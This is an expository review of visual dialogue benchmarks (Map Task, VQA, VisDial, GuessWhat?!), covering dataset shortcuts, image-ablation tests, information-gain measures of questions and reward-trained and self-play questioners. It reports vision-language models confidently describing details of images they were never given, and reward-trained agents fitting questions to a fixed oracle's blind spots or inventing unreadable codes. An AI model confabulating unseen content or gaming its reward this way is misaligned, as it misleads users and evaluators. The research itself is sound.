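The Human Communication Research Centre (HCRC), a British research group, published the Map Task in 1991 to collect unscripted speech under controlled conditions. As the HCRC describes it, two people sit facing each other, each with a map that the other can't see. Only the instruction giver's map has a route drawn on it, and the pair's shared aim is to reproduce that route on the instruction follower's map. The researchers tell them at the start that the maps differ, and leave them to discover how.

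Each map has about a dozen labelled drawings of landmarks, such as a white cottage or an oak forest. Most are the same on both maps. The HCRC built in three kinds of mismatch:

- Some landmarks are on one map and missing from the other.
- Some are in the same place but have different names.
- Some appear twice on the giver's map, once near the route and once further away, while the follower has only the distant one.

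The doubled landmarks can confuse the players, because both can say the same name and mean different places. They account for a disproportionately large share of the misunderstandings that recent annotators have found in the recordings.

Sixty-four Glasgow undergraduates took part in 128 conversations, which total about 18 hours. Each person was the giver twice and the follower twice, keeping the same role throughout each conversation. To score a conversation, the researchers laid a grid of one-centimetre squares over the two routes and counted the squares between them. This score is as objective as any in VisDial or GuessWhat?!, but it applies to the whole conversation and doesn't show whether any particular reply was good.

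The Map Task players are unequal on the first two columns of the table, since only the giver knows the route and only the follower can draw. But either may say anything at any time. The HCRC's manual for classifying what they said has twelve categories, including giving instructions, explaining, acknowledging and clarifying. Two are for questions about whether communication is working. As Carletta and colleagues (1997) define them, a speaker asks an "align" question to get evidence that information they just gave was received, and a "check" question to confirm something they think they could already infer. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (2025) reproduces an extract in which a follower makes a check by repeating the giver's "a meadow" as "a vast meadow". In VisDial, the answerer could not ask either kind of question.

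*The HCRC Map Task Corpus* (Thompson, Anderson and colleagues, 1993) reports that givers, who had the route, spoke 104,828 words, more than twice the followers' 47,470. Both roles took almost the same number of turns, 10,678 for givers and 10,573 for followers, so a giver's average turn was about ten words long and a follower's four or five.

Followers introduced new items as well as acknowledging instructions. In the half of the conversations that Thompson and colleagues analysed for this, followers brought up about four new items per conversation and givers about ten. Givers introduced more than six of their ten as questions, such as "you got an extinct volcano?" In VisDial, by contrast, the better-informed player may not ask questions. Routes tended to be more accurate when givers introduced more items as questions. They also tended to be more accurate when followers gave informative replies,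 such as saying that there was no extinct volcano on their map. These correlations fit the idea that questions from the better-informed player help, though a careful giver might do better for other reasons as well.

### Who does the talking?

Ilinykh and colleagues compared the Map Task with MeetUp!, whose players have no assigned roles. For each conversation, they divided the more talkative player's contribution by the less talkative player's, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal shares. For words, the ratio was 2.4 in MeetUp! and 2.8 in the Map Task. For turns, it was 1.7 in MeetUp! and 1.3 in the Map Task. One player therefore tended to take the lead even without assigned roles, and turns were shared more evenly in the Map Task.

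These ratios compare the more talkative player with the less talkative one, regardless of role, so they differ from the totals for givers and followers. In the Map Task, givers and followers took almost the same number of turns overall, at 1.01 to 1. The ratio of 1.3 means that one player usually took more turns in a given conversation, but that player was sometimes the giver and sometimes the follower.

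The comparison is rough. MeetUp! players typed, and their conversations averaged only 13 turns, so a split of eight to five gives a ratio of 1.6. Map Task players spoke, for 166 turns on average, and each "uh-huh" counted as a turn brings the ratio closer to 1. An even share of turns also doesn't show that a conversation is rich. A complete VisDial conversation has ten questions and ten answers, so its ratio is exactly 1, lower than in either game.

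The Map Task shows that unequal information need not make a conversation poor. Its players had different maps and different jobs, yet both checked, corrected and questioned each other. If the conversations in VisDial and GuessWhat?! lack these exchanges, the restriction on moves is a more likely cause than unequal information, though the Map Task also differs from them in its mismatched maps, shared goal and use of speech instead of typing.

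To separate these causes, an experiment has to change what people may do while keeping their information the same. The Map Task does this mildly by using a small barrier to keep half of the participants from seeing their partners' faces. These pairs used 22% more turns and 18% more words. Thompson and colleagues presume that without nods and glances, the pairs needed to confirm things aloud more often. They could make up for the lost signals this way because nothing limited what they said, unlike the listeners whom Krauss and Weinheimer kept from talking back.

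## Can a model score well without the image or the conversation?

Researchers can check whether a program needs the picture or the dialogue history by removing one of them and seeing how far the score falls. If the score barely changes, the program can earn most of it without the missing input. A program that has never seen the breakfast table might still answer "How many of the cups are empty?" correctly, because "2" is a common answer to questions that begin "How many".

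A good score without the picture shows that the dataset has shortcuts, patterns in the questions and answers that make looking unnecessary. It doesn't show that a program given the picture uses those shortcuts. To find that out, researchers have to change the picture or break the pattern and see whether the program's answers change as they should.

### Questions from people who can see the picture

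VQA's best-known shortcut arises because the question writers could see the photograph, and few people would ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture without one. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that a program that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a ..." would be right 87% of the time, without reading the rest of the question. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many".

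Programs easily learn patterns in the questions and answers. Goyal and colleagues trained one on that text alone, and it scored 48.2%. The winner of the 2016 VQA contest, which also received the photographs, scored 60.4%, so the text-only program reached about four fifths of the winner's score.

Even if "yes" and "no" had been equally common across the dataset, a question's opening words would still have predicted its answer. Questions beginning "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes" 98% of the time, and those beginning "Is the man standing" had the answer "no" 69% of the time. To build VQA v2, a rebalanced version of the dataset, Goyal and colleagues tried to pair every question with two photographs that gave it different answers. For each question, a worker saw the 24 photographs most similar to the original and chose one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different.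 If the question was "What is the woman doing?", the new photograph had to have a woman in it. Ten more people then answered the question about the new photograph.

A program that ignores the pictures must give the same answer for both photographs in a pair, so it should get one wrong. But workers found no suitable second photograph for 22% of the questions, sometimes because the object was too small and sometimes because the alternative was too rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. For about 9% of questions, the most common answer was the same for both photographs.

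| Program | Trained and tested on the original data | Trained on the original, tested on the paired data | Trained and tested on the paired data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 27.4% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Receives the question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| 2016 contest winner, with pictures | 60.4% | 54.2% | 59.1% |

The contest winner scored six points lower on the paired test than on the original, and its score on yes/no questions fell from 81.2% to 70.4%. Goyal and colleagues take this as evidence that it had relied on language patterns. The scores may also have dropped because the workers chose each new photograph from among those most similar to the original, and similar photographs are harder to tell apart.

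Another leading program of the time, trained on the original data, gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in 13.5%. After training on the paired data, it gave the same answer in 49.4% of pairs and got both right in 17.7%. The new data made the program rely more on the pictures, but it still often gave the same answer to both photographs when people's answers differed.

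A program given only the question scores lower on VQA v2 than on the first version, and its gap to the contest winner grew from 12 points to 16. It still scores 43% on v2, so the new version reduced the shortcuts but did not remove them all.

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) redivided VQA's questions and pictures between training and testing so that the common answers changed. For example, "tennis" was the most frequent answer to "what sport" questions in training, and "skiing" in the test. Every existing program tested did much worse on the new division. A program that got its answers from the pictures should have lost far less, so the drop is evidence about the programs as well as the dataset.

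### VisDial without the picture

VisDial's questioners could not see the photograph, which removes the reason for the "yes" bias. "Yes" makes up 47% of the VisDial answers that contain a plain "yes" or "no", compared with 61% of the yes/no answers in VQA. But a program can still guess the answer.

Das and colleagues tested this when they introduced VisDial. They trained versions of the same models with and without the picture and the dialogue history, which includes the caption. The late fusion model summarises each input separately and then combines the summaries. The memory network stores each earlier exchange and learns which ones matter for the current question. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks, where 1 is perfect.

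| What the program receives | Late fusion, trained to write answers | Late fusion, trained on the candidate lists | Memory network, trained on the candidate lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.505 | 0.551 | not reported |
| Question and history | 0.506 | 0.558 | 0.585 |
| Question and picture | 0.520 | 0.576 | not reported |
| Question, picture and history | 0.520 | 0.581 | 0.597 |

The image helps only a little. The best model's score drops by 0.012 without it, and that model still beats the late-fusion model given the image, question and conversation. A model that only ranks answers by how common they are scores 0.374, so most of the improvement over that baseline comes from reading the question.

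Das and colleagues also gave people the same test, with ten candidate answers instead of 100. With all the information, people ranked the human answer in their top five 83.8% of the time. This fell to 82.5% without the history and 70.5% without the picture. The best program, which had both, scored 69.4%. A random ordering of ten answers would score 50%, so even people who can't see the picture can rule out many answers by common sense. Some of a program's score without the picture therefore comes from ordinary knowledge of the world, which is useful in conversation but is not evidence of visual grounding.

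### A two-second program

In *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue*, Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues (2018) went further and built a very simple program that never receives the picture or the history. It uses canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method from 1936 that finds what two sets of measurements have in common.

The program turns each word of a question into a list of 300 numbers that reflects the word's meaning, then averages these lists into one for the whole question. It does the same for each answer. Canonical correlation analysis then finds a way to convert both kinds of list so that questions line up as closely as possible with their own answers. For each VisDial test question, the program converts the question and its 100 candidate answers, then ranks the candidates by how closely they line up with the question. For "What colour is the bear?", it ranked "White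 and brown" first, "Brown and white" second, and the human answer, "Floral white", well below them.

The program has about 180,000 parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as the neural networks of the time. It trained in two seconds, while one of those networks took about 200,000 seconds, or more than two days. On average, it ranked the human answer 16.2th, while the three leading programs in the comparison ranked it between 14.2th and 16.8th.

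Three of VisDial's creators replied in *Response to "Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue"* (Das, Parikh and Batra, 2019) that the simple program did well on only one measure, the average position it gave the human answer. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.303, lower than the 0.374 for ranking answers by popularity, and it put the human answer first 16.8% of the time, compared with more than 42% for the leading programs. The comparison also included only programs that write their own answers. It left out programs trained on the candidate lists, which had already reached an average position of about 5.5.

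The reply is right that the simple program was not close to the best. The program avoids ranking the right answer very low by identifying what kind of answer a question needs, which is enough for a respectable average position but not for picking the right answer. Its success is a better argument against average position as a measure than against VisDial. The original results are stronger evidence of shortcuts because, as the reply notes, programs that received only the question scored close to those that also received the image and conversation. Das, Parikh and Batra also accepted that VisDial probably has many biases, and suggested that the best test might be for people to talk with a program to get something done.

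Massiceti and colleagues also tested the programs themselves, putting questions about a photograph of a man and a woman sitting in front of a mural to online demonstrations of two published programs. Asked "How many cows are there?", a program answered "Three". Asked about the colour of the remote, it answered "White". Both answers would suit some other picture. A human answerer in VisDial was free to reply that there were no cows. These are a few chosen examples, not a measured rate, but they show programs taking a shortcut even when given the picture.

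In 2020, Massiceti and colleagues proposed scoring a program's own answer against a set of acceptable ones. They again used canonical correlation analysis, this time to pick out acceptable answers for the many questions that human raters hadn't covered. The scoring counts shared words and phrases and measures similarity of meaning. This does little about shortcuts, because a program that guesses "white" without looking at the image matches the acceptable answers as well as one that has looked.

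### How many questions need the conversation?

VisDial's creators expected the conversation history to matter because 98% of the conversations and 38% of the questions contain at least one pronoun. A model asked "Is he eating?" seems to need the earlier turns to know who "he" is.

In *History for Visual Dialog*, Agarwal, Bui and colleagues (2020) showed workers a photograph and one question from the middle of a conversation, without the earlier turns, and asked whether they could answer it. Three workers judged each question, and the researchers kept the 885 on which at least two agreed. Workers said they could confidently answer 67% of these from the picture alone and needed the earlier turns for 11%. The rest called for common sense or a guess, had no clear answer, or were unrelated to the picture.

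Kim, Tan and Bansal (2020), in *Modality-Balanced Models for Visual Dialogue*, had two people judge 1,000 questions and found that 81% needed only the picture and 19% needed the history. The annotators could see the correct answer and had only these two categories to choose from, which probably explains why both figures are higher. In a separate check of 200 questions, only two could be answered from the history alone.

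Many of the pronouns in visual dialogue questions don't refer to anything. Agarwal and colleagues found that questions such as "Is it sunny?" were the most frequent kind. Other pronouns are easy to work out without the conversation history. In "What is he eating?", for example, "he" is clear when the photograph shows only one boy.

The history still improves programs' scores, but in an odd pattern. Agarwal and colleagues adapted the program that had won the 2019 VQA contest and tested it with and without the history. With the history, its mean reciprocal rank, which counts only the answer the human gave, rose from 0.597 to 0.643. Its NDCG, which gives credit for any answer that raters accepted, rose only from 0.599 to 0.603. On the 97 questions that needed the history, the mean reciprocal rank rose by 0.057, not much more than the 0.047 rise across all questions.

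If the history mainly helped the program understand the questions, it should have helped much more with questions whose meaning depends on it. Kim and colleagues found a similar split between the two measures, and suggest that programs memorise keywords and patterns from the history. One such pattern might be the answerer's habits, since a person who has typed "yeah" three times will probably type it again. Predicting such habits raises the score on the first measure but has little to do with following a conversation.

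Agarwal and colleagues found that, on the 97 questions, every version of their program that used the history beat the version that didn't. They conclude that VisDial has too few such questions for its overall score to measure conversation well, and they published the 97 as a separate, harder test.

### Labels in place of pictures

The GuessWhat?! results look more extreme, since the best early programs for answering and guessing didn't use the picture at all. De Vries and colleagues tried many combinations of inputs for their oracle program:

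| What the oracle program receives | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always answers "no") | 50.9% |
| Question | 41.2% |
| Question and whole picture | 39.8% |
| Question and close-up of the object | 29.2% |
| Question, object's category and position | 21.5% |
| Question, category, position and close-up | 22.1% |
| Question, category, position and whole picture | 23.5% |

The best-scoring version is given, for example, the information that the target is a cup in the lower left of the photograph, but nothing else about how the scene looks. Adding the picture lowered its score slightly.

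This result means something different from the VQA and VisDial ones. Given only the question, the program still gets 41.2% of answers wrong, so the wording gives little away, as de Vries and colleagues had hoped when they designed the game. The program doesn't need the picture because it is given the target's name and position. These come from people who had already outlined and named the objects in COCO's photographs. The program can use those labels to answer questions like "Is it a cup?" and "Is it on the left?"

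The guesser program receives the category and position of every object in the list. It was wrong 38.7% of the time without the picture and 39.5% with it. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the summary of the picture was too coarse and the questions and labels already contained most of the visual information.

Some questions, such as "Is it the red one?", can't be answered from an object's category and position, and a stronger image-recognition network might have helped with them. The 2016 results therefore show that the programs could do fairly well using labels, and that image features of that period added nothing. They don't show that a program without the image could match people, because people picked the wrong object far less often than the programs did.

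### Current models with the picture withheld

All of these programs are far weaker than today's vision-language models, which use a great deal of general knowledge to answer questions. Recent studies have repeated the test on these newer models, mostly with single questions, so the results apply more directly to visual question answering than to dialogue.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro questions from six widely used tests without the accompanying images or videos, and didn't mention that anything was missing. The models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. On a separate set of 200 questions with no pictures, the models they tested confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy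 fell on all three tests they tried.

A small text-only model was trained on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray test. On new questions from the same test, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, without receiving any X-rays. This is very strong evidence that the test contains shortcuts, but it is not evidence that the other models used them.

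The 70–80% figure needs careful interpretation because models can score points on these tests by guessing. One of the six has only yes/no questions, so random guessing would be right about half the time. A model that scored 80% with the pictures and 50% by guessing without them would keep 62.5% of its accuracy without having found any shortcut.

Asadi and colleagues' remedy has the same difficulty. They deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which removed about three quarters of each test. On a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1's accuracy with the images then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. If three models guessed at random, at least one would be right on about 49% of such questions, so the method deletes many questions only because a model guessed correctly by chance. It also keeps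 the questions on which a model's initial guess is wrong.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compares such results with chance. For 46% of 4,751 questions, at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered correctly without the image. On multiple-choice questions the figure was 61%, but five random guessers would have reached 70% by the same measure. On open-ended questions, which have no options to guess from, it was only 17.5%, and this is the clearest sign of real shortcuts.

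Scores without the image vary widely between tests. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49–60% without the image and 57–94% with it. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), whose questions were designed to resist guessing, models answered 5–9% of the basic questions correctly without the image and 40–69% with it. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved two of 85 problems without the image and, with the same settings, two with it. That test has no shortcut in its text, but it is so hard for the model that the scores don't show what the image adds.

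### Where the shortcuts come from

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish two ways a model can answer without the image. It may already know the answer, as when it estimates a refrigerator's height from what refrigerators are usually like, or the test's answers may follow a pattern. In one test of spatial judgement, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2", much like VQA's "How many" questions a decade earlier. In another, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that ask whether books or some other object is closer to the camera.

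To tell whether a text-only model is using patterns in the test or what it already knows, Brown and colleagues divide the questions into five parts, train the model on four, and test it on the fifth, repeating until every part has been tested. If training improves the score a lot, the test has patterns that a model can learn. On the spatial test with the counting questions, the text-only model's score rose from 24.7 to 42.7 out of 100. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures, the score barely changed, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image, probably by using what it already knew.

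The method is an audit of the test and doesn't show what any particular model does. But Brown and colleagues also trained a vision-language model on 10,000 further questions written from the spatial test's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it, so most of what it learned did not require the video.

Withholding the picture can also hide shortcuts. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compared LLaVA, a vision-language model, with the language model it is built on, using text-only questions. LLaVA did worse, so a model may score badly without a picture partly because it is not used to questions without one.

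### When the model does have the picture

Testing a model without the image doesn't show what it does with the image. As *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out, nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model used the image. Researchers have to infer it by comparing answers, and they learn more by changing the image than by removing it.

In one test from *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked seven downloadable models yes/no questions about whether an object was in a photograph. Without the image, all seven fell to around chance, so they were using it. But when the researchers blacked out the object itself, the models still said it was there 67–94% of the time. When the researchers replaced it with something unrelated, six models still said "yes" in 27–63% of cases, though the right answer was always "no". If a photograph shows a baseball player, a model may answer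 that there is a glove because there usually is one. Withholding the whole image would not reveal this shortcut, because it depends on the rest of the picture.

The newest models may be less prone to answering from expectation instead of from the image. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026 on pictures that contradict expectation. In the part of the experiment meant to study models siding with expectation over the picture, each model did so on only two to four items, too few to analyse. The paper excluded about a tenth of the replies because they matched neither the expected answer nor the one in the picture.

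## Does winning a guessing game show that a model asks good questions?

A guessing game scores the questioner only on the final pick. A model might win because its questions narrowed the choice, or because the guesser would have picked correctly after almost any conversation. To tell the two apart, researchers have to judge the questions themselves.

### Measuring a question

Cognitive scientists often judge a question by its expected information gain. This is the amount by which the question should reduce the asker's uncertainty, averaged over the possible answers. They measure uncertainty as entropy, H, in bits:

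H = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h)

Here p(h) is the probability that candidate h is the target, and the sum runs over all the candidates. When n candidates are equally likely, H is simply log₂ n. For a yes/no question,

expected information gain = H(before) − [p(yes) × H(after "yes") + p(no) × H(after "no")]

Suppose the breakfast photograph has eight possible targets, about the usual number in GuessWhat?! according to *Answerer in Questioner's Mind* (2018). The questioner starts with log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. If four of the eight objects are on the left, either answer to "Is it on the left?" leaves four candidates, or 2 bits of uncertainty. The questioner therefore gains 1 bit, the most that a yes/no question can provide.

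"Is it the jug?" does worse. The answer is "yes" one time in eight, which identifies the object, and "no" seven times in eight, which leaves seven candidates, or 2.81 bits of uncertainty. The expected uncertainty falls from 3 bits to ⅞ × 2.81, or 2.46 bits, so the question gains only 0.54 bits. "Is it on the table?" gains nothing if all eight objects are on the table.

With eight objects, a player who halves the set with each question needs three questions. A player who asks about the objects one at a time needs 4.4 on average and sometimes seven. De Vries and colleagues found that people playing GuessWhat?! fall between these two strategies.

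### How people ask

Testoni, Bernardi and Ruggeri (2023), in *The Efficiency of Question-Asking Strategies in a Real-World Visual Search Task*, calculated the expected information gain of people's questions in about 19,000 successful GuessWhat?! games. To work out which objects each answer ruled out, they had a program answer every question for every object in the picture, and kept the objects that got the same answer as the target. To check the program, they asked 24 students to do the same by hand for a sample of 172 games. The students agreed with the program about as well as with one another.

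The researchers compared people with two simulated players that asked the same number of questions. The optimal player always split the remaining objects as evenly as possible, and the random player split them at random. Over whole games, people's questions gained more information than the random player's and less than the optimal player's. But when the researchers stopped counting as soon as one object remained, the random player did better than people.

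The random player is a fairly strong opponent. If a coin toss assigns each of eight objects to one of two groups, asking whether the target is in the first group gains about 0.9 bits on average, far more than asking "Is it the jug?" The simulated player also never has to put its question into words, whereas a person has to find a property, such as colour or position, that the objects in one group share and the others lack.

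People also asked many questions that gained no information, especially at the beginning and end of a game. In pictures with many objects, 9% of people's opening questions gained none, compared with 2% of the random player's. For example, someone might ask "Is it an animal?" when every candidate is an animal. Once the answers had left only one candidate, people asked 1.13 more questions on average. These usually summed up what they had learned, and 70% of them got a "yes".

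Testoni and colleagues suggest that the opening questions help the players agree on what they are choosing among, and that the final ones let the questioner double-check. Both are forms of conversational grounding. The formula assigns these questions no value because it assumes that every answer is right and that the questioner knows the list of candidates. Neither is true in GuessWhat?!, where the questioner sees the list only when ready to guess. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, three answers are all correct only 73% of the time, so a confirming question is worth asking.

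So expected information gain measures how well a question narrows the choice, and it undervalues questions that check understanding.

### Learning to ask by imitation, then by reward

The first question generators learned by imitation. De Vries and colleagues trained theirs to predict the next word in human conversations, not to find the object. Their guesser model picked the wrong object 38.7% of the time when given human conversations and 53.2% of the time when given conversations between the question generator and the oracle model. They also trained the generator on the oracle model's answers, since it would receive those in play, but this raised the error to 66.0%.

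Shekhar, Venkatesh and colleagues (2018) point out in *Beyond task success* that the GuessWhat?! team later lowered the best of these success rates from 46.8% to 40.8%, which raises the error to 59.2%.

In *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems* (2017), Strub, de Vries and colleagues trained the question generator to win. They started with a generator that imitated people, because one choosing at random among nearly 5,000 words would almost never produce a usable question. It then played games with the oracle and guesser models, which stayed fixed, and received a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. After each game, training made the generator's word choices more likely if the reward was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower.

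On new photographs, the success rate rose from about 38% to 52%. Shekhar and colleagues got 56% when they ran the published code. The generator also learned to stop after 4.1 questions on average, although the reward did not penalize asking more.

But the reward-trained generator used only 1,194 different words over the test games, while the imitating one used 2,893. In one game that it won, the reward-trained generator asked in turn about a person, a glove and an umbrella, and ended with "is it on on far right?" Strub and colleagues observed that it tended to ask about an object's category or its position in the picture. These are the two facts about the target that the oracle model receives, so the generator had fitted its questions to what the oracle could answer.

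Scores kept rising. In *Answer-Driven Visual State Estimator for Goal-Oriented Visual Dialogue* (2020), a reward-trained program won 71.3% of games on new photographs. In *Guessing State Tracking for Visual Dialogue* (2020), another won 83.3% of games with new targets in photographs it had seen in training. People won 84.4% of all games and about 91% of the games they finished.

### Similar scores, different conversations

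Shekhar and colleagues compared the reward-trained program with their own, which won about as often. In theirs, the question generator and the guesser share one summary of the picture and the conversation, and learn together. After a stage of imitation, the program plays new games with the oracle model. The guesser and the shared summary learn from the outcomes, while the question generator trains again on human conversations every few rounds. The researchers call this cooperative learning. Each program asked eight questions per game.

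| Questioner | Games won | Games with a question repeated word for word | Questions about location | Questions about colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program, imitation only | 40.7% | 93.5% | 47% | 3% |
| Joint program, imitation only | 49.7% | 55.8% | 37% | 13% |
| Joint program, cooperative learning | 58.4% | 52.2% | 39% | 13% |
| Reward-trained program | 56.3% | 96.5% | 75% | 0.1% |
| People | 84.6% | 0.8% | 40% | 16% |

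The last two programs' win rates differ by about two points, but the reward-trained one repeated itself in almost every game and hardly ever asked about colour. In a game about a tray of doughnuts, it established that the target was a doughnut and not on the left, then asked "is it in top?" four times, got "yes" each time, and lost.

Some of this repetition comes from the test, which made the programs ask all eight questions even if the reward-trained one had run out of useful questions after four. People could stop whenever they liked. Some of the same researchers had already built a program that decides when to stop, and it repeated itself less. Still, the joint program faced the same rule and repeated itself in about half as many games as the reward-trained one.

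The preference for location is easier to justify. In *On the role of effective and referring questions in GuessWhat?!*, Mazuecos, Testoni and colleagues (2020) measured how often the standard oracle model answered people's questions correctly. It was right on 94% of questions about what kind of object the target was, but on only 63% of those about colour. A questioner that avoids colour is therefore adapting sensibly to an oracle that can't see it. A human partner can see colour, so avoiding it with a person means giving up questions they could easily answer.

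### Does better language help to win?

Testoni and Bernardi (2021), in *The Interplay of Task Success and Dialogue Quality*, extended the comparison to GuessWhich and to MutualFriends, a text-only game in which two players work out which friend they have in common. They measured how much a program's language differs from people's with a single score that combines several measures, including range of vocabulary, repetition and overlap with the words people used in the same game. Across the programs and games, this score had almost no correlation with success (coefficient below 0.15).

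Testoni and Bernardi also followed the models through training. In all three games, success peaked early, while the models' language kept becoming more humanlike. Researchers usually keep the version with the highest success rate, and they argue that this stops a model before its language has developed.

A good GuessWhich score is very weak evidence that a model asks good questions. The questioner ranked the hidden photograph about as well before the conversation as after it, probably because the caption had already given it most of the information it could use. The scores are also less impressive than they sound, since an average percentile of 96% in a pool of 2,000 photographs puts the right one about 80th.

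In GuessWhat?!, the success rate rose with each question, so the conversation does matter. When Testoni and Bernardi gave the joint program's guesser human conversations instead of its own, its success rate rose from 52.1% to 60.6%. Most of this improvement came from the human questions rather than the human answers, since the rate fell by only 2.5 points when they kept the questions and had the oracle model answer them.

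People's advantage may come partly from uncommon words. More than half the vocabulary appears fewer than 15 times in the training games, and the programs rarely use these words. In one game, a person asked about a pancake and then an egg, and the guesser found the target from that conversation. The program asked about a pizza instead, and lost. In games where people had used at least one rare word, the program won 45% of the time, compared with 53.3% overall. Those games were also harder (people needed 7.8 questions on average instead of 4.7), so the missing words may explain only some of the difference.

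### Questions that rule something out

Mazuecos and colleagues proposed a simpler test than expected information gain. They call a question effective if its answer rules out at least one object that is not the target. The test treats a question that rules out one object the same as one that rules out half of them, but it marks as ineffective any question that repeats or paraphrases an earlier one, or whose answer follows from earlier ones.

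| Questioner (five questions per game) | Games won | Effective questions | Effective, in games won | Effective, in games lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 40.8% | 38.8% | 37.4% | 39.8% |
| Joint program, imitation only | 47.8% | 42.2% | 39.9% | 44.6% |
| Joint program, cooperative learning | 53.7% | 44.7% | 42.6% | 47.8% |
| Reward-trained program | 58.4% | 48.6% | 45.1% | 52.9% |
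| VDST, a later program that tracks each object's probability | 64.4% | 52.9% | 51.0% | 57.4% |
| People (5.3 questions on average) | 84.1% | 56.9% | 57.3% | 54.7% |

Mazuecos and colleagues emphasise that the programs asked a smaller share of effective questions in the games they won than in the games they lost. This is probably because pictures with many objects are harder and also give each question more objects to rule out, rather than because effective questions do harm.

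Among the programs, however, the ranking by games won is the same as the ranking by effective questions when each game has five questions. Task success is therefore some evidence of how well a program narrows the choice, though it doesn't measure repetition or vocabulary. The effective-question figure for people is probably too low, because a question counts as ineffective if it only rules out objects that are visible in the picture but missing from the dataset's list.

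People and programs differ much more in how often they ask for confirmation. Mazuecos and colleagues call a question referring if the answer is yes for the target and no for everything else in the picture. An example is "first cow near us on the right?" People ended 26% of their games with a referring question. No program did so in more than 7.4%, and VDST, the program that won most often, did so in 1.8%. People won 95% of the games they ended this way and 80% of the rest. Asking for confirmation may have prevented some mistakes, but players need a particular object in mind to ask such a question, so those who asked may already have been close to the answer.

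### When the answers are wrong

Mazuecos, Blackburn and Benotti (2021), in *The impact of answers in referential visual dialog*, isolated the effect of the answers on the questioner's score. They took games that people had won, kept the human questions, and replaced the answers with those of four oracle models. The joint program's guesser then picked an object based on each conversation. An answer counts as wrong here if it differs from the human oracle's.

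| Who answered | Wrong answers | Games the guesser won |
|---|---|---|
| People | none, by definition | 62.2% |
| A newer model that sees the picture | 16.1% | 59.7% |
| Model given the object's category and position | 22.0% | 59.4% |
| Model given its position and a close-up | 25.6% | 52.7% |
| Model given its position only | 31.7% | 46.9% |

The questions are identical in every row, yet the success rate varies by 15 points. One wrong answer can lose the game. In a game about a white ship, the person asked whether the target was a ship, whether it was white and whether it was under the plane, slightly to the left. The standard oracle model got only the last question wrong, and the guesser picked the wrong object.

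In the first row, the guesser lost 38% of the games, even though it had the same questions and answers that had led human questioners to the target every time. A program that asked questions exactly as people do would therefore still have scored about 62% with this guesser. A low success rate is weak evidence of bad questions, and a high one may reflect a better guesser.

### The risk of self-play

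Two programs that learn by playing with each other can succeed without using language as people do. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) studied this with 64 artificial objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. The answerer saw an object, and the questioner had two rounds to find out two of its properties, such as colour and shape. The programs exchanged symbols with no preset meaning and received the same reward.

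In the first version, each program could choose from 64 symbols. The answerer mostly ignored the questions and used the two symbols it sent as a code for the whole object. The programs scored almost perfectly on objects they had trained on. On new combinations of properties, for which they had no agreed code, they succeeded 25.6% of the time.

Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabulary to three symbols for the questioner, one for each property, and twelve for the answerer, one for each value. The resulting language was still unreadable. The questioner used its first symbol to announce which pair of properties it needed, and its second had no consistent meaning. The answerer's two symbols together identified a pair of values, but neither had a meaning of its own.

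The code became readable only when the researchers limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The answerer could no longer tell the first round from the second, so each symbol had to mean the same thing in both. The questioner then used one symbol to ask about colour, one for shape and one for style, and the answerer replied with the value. The programs scored almost perfectly in training in all three versions, so those scores could not show which language a person could have understood.

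Programs first trained on human conversations are less free to invent a code, but the mix of questions they ask can still drift away from people's. This happened when Shekhar and colleagues trained their joint program on games it had played itself. Each time they trained it on human conversations again, the mix moved back toward people's.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested whether gains from self-play carry over to games with people. They compared two versions of the answerer in GuessWhich, one trained only on human conversations and the other trained further by self-play with a reward. The second version had done clearly better in games between programs, but it had no such advantage when people asked the questions. The researchers concluded that progress in one setting does not seem to predict progress in the other. In their experiment the person asks and the program replies, so it tests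 the program's answers. A matching test of a questioner would put a program's questions to people and let people make the guess.

All the question generators described here are small networks that learned to ask from the game's own conversations. Current vision-language models already have fluent English and a far larger vocabulary, so the small networks' repetition rates are a poor guide to how these models would ask questions. Their success rate would still depend on who answers and who guesses, and would not separately measure whether they checked that the other player had understood.

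## Why do the conversations come out as uniform question-answer pairs?

A VisDial conversation alternates between question and answer from the first message to the last, and so does a GuessWhat?! game until the questioner guesses. The dialogue researcher David Schlangen and several colleagues blame the rules for this pattern. They first made the case in *MeetUp! A Task For Modelling Visual Dialogue* (Schlangen, Ilinykh and Zarrieß, 2018) and developed it in two papers the following year. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

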